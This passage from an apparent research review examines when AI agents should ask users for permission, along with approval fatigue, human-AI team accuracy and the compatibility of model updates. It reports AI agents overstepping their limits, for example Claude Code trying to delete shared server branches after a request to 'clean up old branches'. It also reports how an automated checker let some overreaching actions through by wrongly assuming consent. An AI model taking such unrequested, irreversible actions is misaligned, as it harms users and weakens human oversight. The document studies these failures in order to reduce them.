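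An agent that lacks a fact may be able to search for it before asking the user. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to ask at once when the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search when it is 3, and after six when it is 60. Searching first works for a question such as which of two reports the user means, but is less likely to settle whether the user would allow a deletion.

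### When the agent misjudges what the user expects

The value of p depends on the agent's estimate of what the user wants and expects, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent takes "tidy" as permission to delete files permanently and puts p at 0.1%. The expected loss is then 0.3 minutes, less than the half-minute a question would take, so the agent deletes the file without asking. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is actually 30 minutes.

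The same mistake does no harm with the bin, because going ahead was right anyway. If the agent instead overestimates p at 40%, it asks one unnecessary question about the bin and still asks before deleting permanently. To delete permanently without asking, the agent would have to be confident that p is below 1 in 600, and an ambiguous request can hardly justify that much confidence. So when p is uncertain, the agent should lean towards asking before it does anything that nobody can undo.

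Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". It tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Anthropic built a second model to check such actions before they run. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the checker let 17% through, which is only about nine cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

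### DelegationBench

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how models make this decision in 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. A model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs that were meant to differ in one feature: whether the user had requested the action, how much was at stake, whether the action could be undone, or whether other people would see it. For example, one pair contrasts moving a file to the bin with deleting it permanently.

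In the first setting, ten models saw a proposed action and chose a response. In the second, they received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. They could still ask the user, but they didn't see the proposed action. The table covers six of the models.

| Model | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting | Largest change in rate of acting between formats (points) |
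| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% | 52.5 |

The last column comes from presenting the same decisions in five equivalent formats, such as a menu, a shorter version and an open question. For GPT-OSS-20B, wording the options like a policy changed how often it chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. The user's likely objection and the possible loss were the same in every format, so they can't explain the shift. A model tested in one format can therefore look much more or less cautious than it would in another.

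All ten models asked less often when they had to act. The reason isn't clear, because the two settings differ in several ways. For instance, a model that chooses its own action may pick a safer one and so have less need to ask. But the result is a good reason not to treat a model's answers about proposed actions as an estimate of how often it will check with its user.

The right answers are also uncertain. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79 of the 156. When the user hadn't requested an action, every model became 78 to 100 points less likely to take it, while the share of the students' votes for acting fell by only 28 points, from 80.6% to 52.8%.

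Models did much better with explicit rules. Three of them averaged 97% to 100% accuracy when a written policy determined whether to act or ask. The test put the rule and the facts together in a short prompt, while a real instruction may be hours old, so this result is consistent with the reports of ignored instructions. It suggests that users should state their limits and that software should keep them in the agent's context.

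### Rules that users write themselves

Standing rules could spare people from having to decide on every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

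Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

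| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they scored 20 points lower than people who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also scored 14.5 points lower than people who used automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved compared with approving every action could be due to chance.

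The rules were weak because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions. "Allow" rules let through only 15 more. The "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions, but they also blocked 11 of the 385 necessary ones. No task that day required private information, so participants could have blocked all access to it without hindering their tasks, but only 10 of 35 did.

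People who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the remaining prompts went to participants who were probably more willing to approve. This could explain part of the high approval rate, but it can't explain why the group stopped less overreach overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

The percentage stopped isn't a pure measure of protection either. Overreach meant anything outside the assigned tasks, and some of it was welcome. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Participants also had no money or private messages of their own at stake. Still, under their own rules, participants in the third group were asked about 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take, and they approved 24. People can therefore approve an action when prompted that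 they would have refused in advance, and it's hard to say which answer an agent should respect.

### Regret about an email that was good enough

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied what happens when an agent acts without asking. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five tasks with made-up documents and rated each task from 1 to 5. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first.

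| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a final assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the lack of a confirmation step, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without their approval. It also appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file.

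One student had told the agent to send the email but still wanted to see it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The chance that a user will object therefore has to be estimated for the particular email, since a user may be almost certain to want an email sent and still be quite likely to object to one of its sentences.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that irreversibility and visibility to others seem to matter more than high stakes, since checking a graded assignment caused little concern. However, although the assignment was important, the agent's own action risked little, because it only identified the right file and the student could check it before submitting. The email task also had the lowest success rating, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so poorer work or the order may explain some of the lost trust. Even so, the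 students' reaction suggests a weakness in the models that DelegationBench tested, because their willingness to act hardly changed when other people would see the result.

### Whether approval becomes automatic

The usual objection to asking for permission more often is approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe.

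Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these requests early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

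The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so most of the failure must have another cause, such as not understanding the command or not caring about a test environment that wasn't theirs. People may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated checker.

Evidence from ordinary work is less conclusive. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the study had no measure of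 code quality, and if the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable.

Inattentive approval changes the rule for asking. If r is the share of unwanted actions that the user catches, a question is worth its cost when

r × p × L > c

With r = 0.136, asking before the permanent deletion reduces the expected loss of 30 minutes by about 4.1 minutes, so it is still worth half a minute of attention. But an expected loss of 25.9 minutes remains. Moving the file to the bin without asking would reduce the loss to 0.2 minutes.

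When users approve requests without paying attention, they can also distort the agent's estimate of p. Suppose a user would object to 10 of 100 requests if they read each one carefully, but they notice only two of those 10. An agent that learns from the answers will conclude that p is 2%, not 10%, and ask less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

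### Asking less often and showing more

An approval request is easier to judge when it shows what will happen. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of uninformative requests, such as ones that named a script without showing what it would do. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. These figures show that users don't approve everything automatically, but they don't measure how well users spot danger, because people may reject a plan in favour of another design.

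Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo those changes. YoloFS interrupts the user mainly for access to sensitive files, because reading a password cannot be undone. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents had the same 99% success rate as without YoloFS and needed fewer interactions with the user.

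This protection covers files but not emails or payments. For an agent that handles all of them, a sensible order is:

1. Remove access that the task doesn't need, using controls on the files, accounts and credentials themselves. An agent working on a test system shouldn't hold a credential that can delete live data.
2. Make the remaining actions reversible where possible, with a bin, a separate copy or a delay before an email goes out.
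3. Block whole categories that the task never requires, and let the user make a one-time exception.
4. Ask about whatever is still hard to undo. Show the full email and its recipient, or the list of files that would disappear.
5. Occasionally replace a prompt with a harmless decoy and count how often users reject it. If they miss most decoys, their approval offers little protection, and the first three steps have to do more of the work.

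## Effects on team performance, including after an update

Correcting a false belief takes effort, and some false beliefs do little harm. One way to tell whether a gap matters is to check whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, and which cases they get wrong. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people see an AI's answer and then accept or overrule it, which is simpler than handing a task to an agent. The part of M_H that matters most here is the person's belief about when the AI is right.

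### Comparing the person, the AI and the team

Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. Let q₁ be how often the team's final answer is right when the AI was right, and q₀ how often it is right when the AI was wrong. Then

team accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

If q₀ is lower than the person's own accuracy on the same cases, the person is relying on the AI where they shouldn't. If q₁ is well below 1, they are overruling the AI when it is right.

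A person and an AI together outperform the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who corrects half of its errors adds 5 percentage points, but changing 5.6% of its right answers to wrong ones cancels that gain. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the person still corrects half of its errors, changing about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones cancels the gain. People therefore need a more accurate picture of a good AI than of a mediocre one to improve on its results.

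Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much a human-AI team could gain. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a factual claim was true. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78.0% of the time (65.3 + 12.7). In general, choosing between two sources can improve on the more accurate one by at most the share of items that only the less accurate one gets right.

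Raters who saw three suggested answers from Sonnet scored 61.7% overall, almost the same as without help. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% where the model was wrong and rose by 7.3 points where it was right. The overall score therefore didn't show that raters corrected the model's mistakes much less often. Having Google's Gemini split each item into smaller questions had a similar effect. Accuracy on unsafe agent plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with suggestions and 84.9% with smaller questions.

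Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants couldn't search the web but the models used for comparison could, so raters sometimes saw worse answers than those models gave. The 12.7% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes.

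### Results with language-model assistants

Other recent studies disagree about whether people and language models do better together. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the answers 667 people gave to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
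| Person alone | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| AI alone | 71% | 39% |
| Estimated gain over the person alone | 24 points | 16 points |
| Estimated switches from wrong to right | 29% | 25% |
| Estimated switches from right to wrong | 8.6% | 12.3% |

People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Even the weak Llama model helped. People also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, which copying its answers can't explain.

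Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Riedl and Weidmann attribute the difference between the two experiments' results to conversation, which lets people question the AI and get more information from it. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

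*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. In the paper's own mathematical model, GPT-4o is among the systems that would do better without the person, which conflicts with Riedl and Weidmann's result. Whether a team does better than either alone seems to depend on the task and on how people combine the AI's evidence with their own.

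How an assistant presents its answers probably matters too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which the model had low confidence, where a second opinion should be most useful. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted 77.0% of the correct ones and 61.0% of the incorrect ones. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this overreliance. This may be why Gemini's smaller questions worked less well in Shi and colleagues' experiment, where the model had usually filled in the answers already (in 96% of cases on one dataset).

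Results were more encouraging in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where reviewers checked court cases against a list of legal requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

### Whether a more accurate picture improves results

Most of these studies don't measure what people believed about the AI. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) measured these beliefs using a word game in which an AI called WordBot gave one-word hints and the player had to guess the target word. The researchers first listened to 11 people think aloud as they played, then wrote a survey based on what they heard. Another 89 people played online and answered the survey. The researchers compared the half who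 won most often ("winners") with the rest ("losers"). A higher survey score means stronger agreement.

| Statement about WordBot | Winners | Losers | p-value | What was true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It adjusts its hints to wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.02 | It rarely did |
| It remembers earlier games | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.01 | It didn't |
| It gives many antonyms as hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 11% of hints were antonyms |
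| It knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.16 | It didn't |

People who lost overestimated WordBot more than those who won. Overestimating it may have hurt their play, since someone who thinks the next hint responds to their last guess will read too much into that hint. But the study can't show which came first, because losing may also have changed what people believed. Winners and losers differed significantly on three of the seven survey questions about WordBot, but these differences might not remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven questions. People who played ten rounds had no more accurate a picture of WordBot than those who played five, so a little more practice doesn't reliably correct false beliefs.

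Riedl and Weidmann found a similar link with language models. They scored people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew or intended. People with higher scores did better with the AI but no better alone, and when a person's score rose from one message to another, the AI's replies tended to improve. But the score doesn't measure whether the person was right about the AI. Someone who thinks about what the AI knows may give it more background, which would improve its replies even if the person's picture of the AI was wrong.

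*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the AI's errors. Players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned defects at random, so players couldn't learn to spot them and could do well only by learning when Marvin erred.

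Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of the player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

Each version of the game had 25 players. Players scored higher when one simple rule described Marvin's errors ("red and square") than when it took two ("red and square, or small and circular"), and lower when objects had more visible features. They also did better when Marvin's errors were more predictable. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the rule, whether on all or just some of them, the share of players making the right choice rose towards 100%. When it erred on 85% of objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share stayed near 50%.

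Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore lead to different team performance. But the payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin erred on 15% of the other objects, accepting its advice on them earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it never erred there, so players had much less to gain from learning the rule. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to filter out careless ones. That probably removed some people who had tried but failed to learn the rule, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

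### Why a better AI can make a worse team

An update to an AI can invalidate what a person has learned about when to trust it. Suppose a person works through 100 cases: 20 of type X, 20 of type Y and 60 of other types. Without help, they get 70% of each type right. Version 1 of the AI gets every X case wrong and all the others right. The person knows this, so they overrule it on X cases and accept its answers on the rest. Version 2 gets every X case right but half of the Y cases wrong.

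| Cases | Version 1 alone | Team with version 1 | Version 2 alone | Team just after the update | Team after relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X (20) | 0 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Y (20) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Other (60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All (100) | 80 | 94 | 90 | 84 | 94 |

After the update, the AI alone gets 10 more cases right than before, but the team gets 10 fewer. This is because the person still overrules the AI on X, where it is now right, and still trusts it on Y, where it now makes mistakes. The team got 14 more cases right than the AI alone before the update, but gets 6 fewer than the AI alone just after it.

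After relearning, the person accepts the AI's answers on X and overrules it on Y. This returns the team to 94, no better than before the update. The person can't tell which Y answers are wrong, so they have to overrule all 20 and get 14 right.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested an update to Marvin, the players' AI teammate. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after 75 of 150 rounds. For one group of players, the new version made errors only on objects the old one also got wrong. For another, it made new kinds of errors. The first group's scores improved, while the second group did worse than players whose Marvin was never updated.

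The payoffs made this outcome likely. A player with perfect knowledge of Marvin's errors would average 3.2 cents per round before the update and 3.4 after it. With a gain of 0.2 cents per round, it would take 80 rounds to recover the 16 cents lost by accepting one wrong answer, and only 75 rounds remained. If a wrong answer lost no more than a right one earned, a better AI could make up for the disruption much sooner.

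### Backward compatibility and its price

Backward compatibility is how far an updated AI is still right in the cases where its earlier version was right. Bansal and colleagues measure it as

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases version 1 gets right)

In the example, version 1 is right in 80 cases and version 2 is right in 70 of those, so C = 70/80 = 0.875. C would be 0 only if version 2 got all 80 of those cases wrong. The paper incorrectly states that C is 0 if all of the new version's errors are new, which is true of all ten of version 2's errors in this example.

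If C is 1, the team can't do worse as long as the person keeps behaving as before, because the AI is still right wherever the person correctly accepted its answer, and nothing changes where they overruled it. A lower C matters less if the new errors fall in cases where the person already overruled the AI.

Ordinary training doesn't optimise for compatibility with the previous version. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second classifier ranked cases by risk better than the first in all three tasks, but the compatibility score C ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Some of these low scores may reflect a change in the threshold for predicting "yes" rather than worse risk estimates for individual cases.

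Updates to language models have the same problem. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama 1 and Llama 2 to the same test of language understanding. The models' accuracy was almost equal, at 72.74% and 72.91%, but Llama 1 was right and Llama 2 was wrong on 10.27% of all questions, which gives C ≈ 0.86. The researchers argue that changes from one wrong answer to another also matter, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistakes.

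Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old models solved 43 to 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. C, the share of those problems that the new model still solved, was therefore at most 1 − 10/125 = 0.92 for each update. C is probably higher for today's best models, which are far stronger and make fewer errors overall, leaving less room for new ones.

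To raise C, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to training. Let L be the usual loss, a number that grows as the new version's answer gets worse. The new loss is

L_c = L + λ·D

where D equals L if version 1 got the case right and 0 if it didn't. A new error therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as an error that version 1 also made.

Suppose developers could train a version 3 that errs on 12 of the X cases and nowhere else. If every error adds 1 to L, version 2 has a total loss of 10(1 + λ) and version 3 has 12, so minimising L selects version 3 when λ is above 0.2. Version 3 is right in 88 cases, two fewer than version 2, but the person can go on overruling X and trusting everything else, so the team stays at 94. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the first gains in compatibility usually reduced the AI's performance only a little, but high compatibility could reduce it a lot.

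Echterhoff and colleagues used a different method, which trains the new model to behave more like the old one where the new model is wrong. For the Llama update, it cut the share of newly wrong answers by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. The researchers think accuracy rose because the updated model combined knowledge from both versions. But when the old model could solve only 3.4% of a set of maths problems, learning from it lowered the new model's score from 30.0% to 27.0%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting an image classifier's performance on old categories may make it worse at learning new ones.

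Developers could also keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. It clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they discuss, by 1.8 points. The gains were limited because the old model got some of these requests wrong that the new model would have got right.

### Telling people what changed

Compatibility would matter less if people could learn about each change. In the example, telling the person that "version 2 is reliable on X but gets half of Y wrong" would take the team from 84 to 94 at once, provided the person believes it and can recognise both types. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users statements like this about how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

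Bansal and colleagues doubt that such messages can replace compatibility. Developers may release updates too often for people to retrain each time, an update can change how the AI handles many cases, and there may be no way to describe the changes that people could use. They see explanation and compatibility as complementary, since a more compatible update leaves less to explain.

The form of the message also matters. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), showing people a transcript of the speech helped them understand where a translation system went wrong, while highlighting suspected errors encouraged them to rely on the system too much. Perhaps people assumed that anything not highlighted was correct.

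Some updates change what an AI can do rather than how often it is right. O'Brien and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python code as an option for paying subscribers, and later turned it on by default. Someone who had correctly learned that the assistant couldn't run code would then have been wrong, and no error would have alerted them.

Little is known about how fast people relearn. Marvin's players, who got feedback on every decision, recovered within the 75 rounds after the update. In Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment, people adjusted quickly once they saw the AI's scores, but they were forming a first impression of its overall ability, which is easier than learning which of its strengths have changed. In the speech translation study, fluent and intermediate speakers of the source language improved with practice, while people with only basic knowledge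 struggled. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people will recover more slowly when they can't see how an update has changed the AI's reasoning, but doesn't test this in an experiment.

People also have fewer chances to notice improvements than new errors. In the example, the person accepts the AI's answers on Y, so they will probably notice the mistakes if they learn the outcomes, because the chance of seeing three Y cases without an error is one in eight. But if they no longer look at the AI's answers on X, they won't find out that it now gets them right. Someone who relearned only Y would bring the team to 88, below the 90 that version 2 achieves alone. Users should occasionally check the AI's answers in cases where they normally ignore it.

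### Measurements before and after a remedy

The same measurements apply to a warning, an explanation, a new permission rule or a more compatible update.

1. Measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on comparable cases. For an agent, count a run as successful only if it completed the task without overreach.
2. Report the team's accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. Include enough of the second kind: an AI that errs 5% of the time makes only about ten errors in 200 cases.
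3. Compare the team's gain with the most that perfect choosing could add. If that is only one or two points, a better picture of the AI's accuracy can't improve results much.
4. Weigh errors by their cost, and record the time people spend.
5. Ask people to predict what the AI will do in specific situations, so that a change in results can be linked to a change in beliefs.
6. For an update, calculate C on cases that users really bring, and list the kinds of case with new errors. Give most weight to those where users currently accept the AI's answers.
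7. Assign people at random to receive the remedy or not. Measure both groups immediately after the change and again until their results level off, because a remedy may only speed up learning that would have happened anyway.
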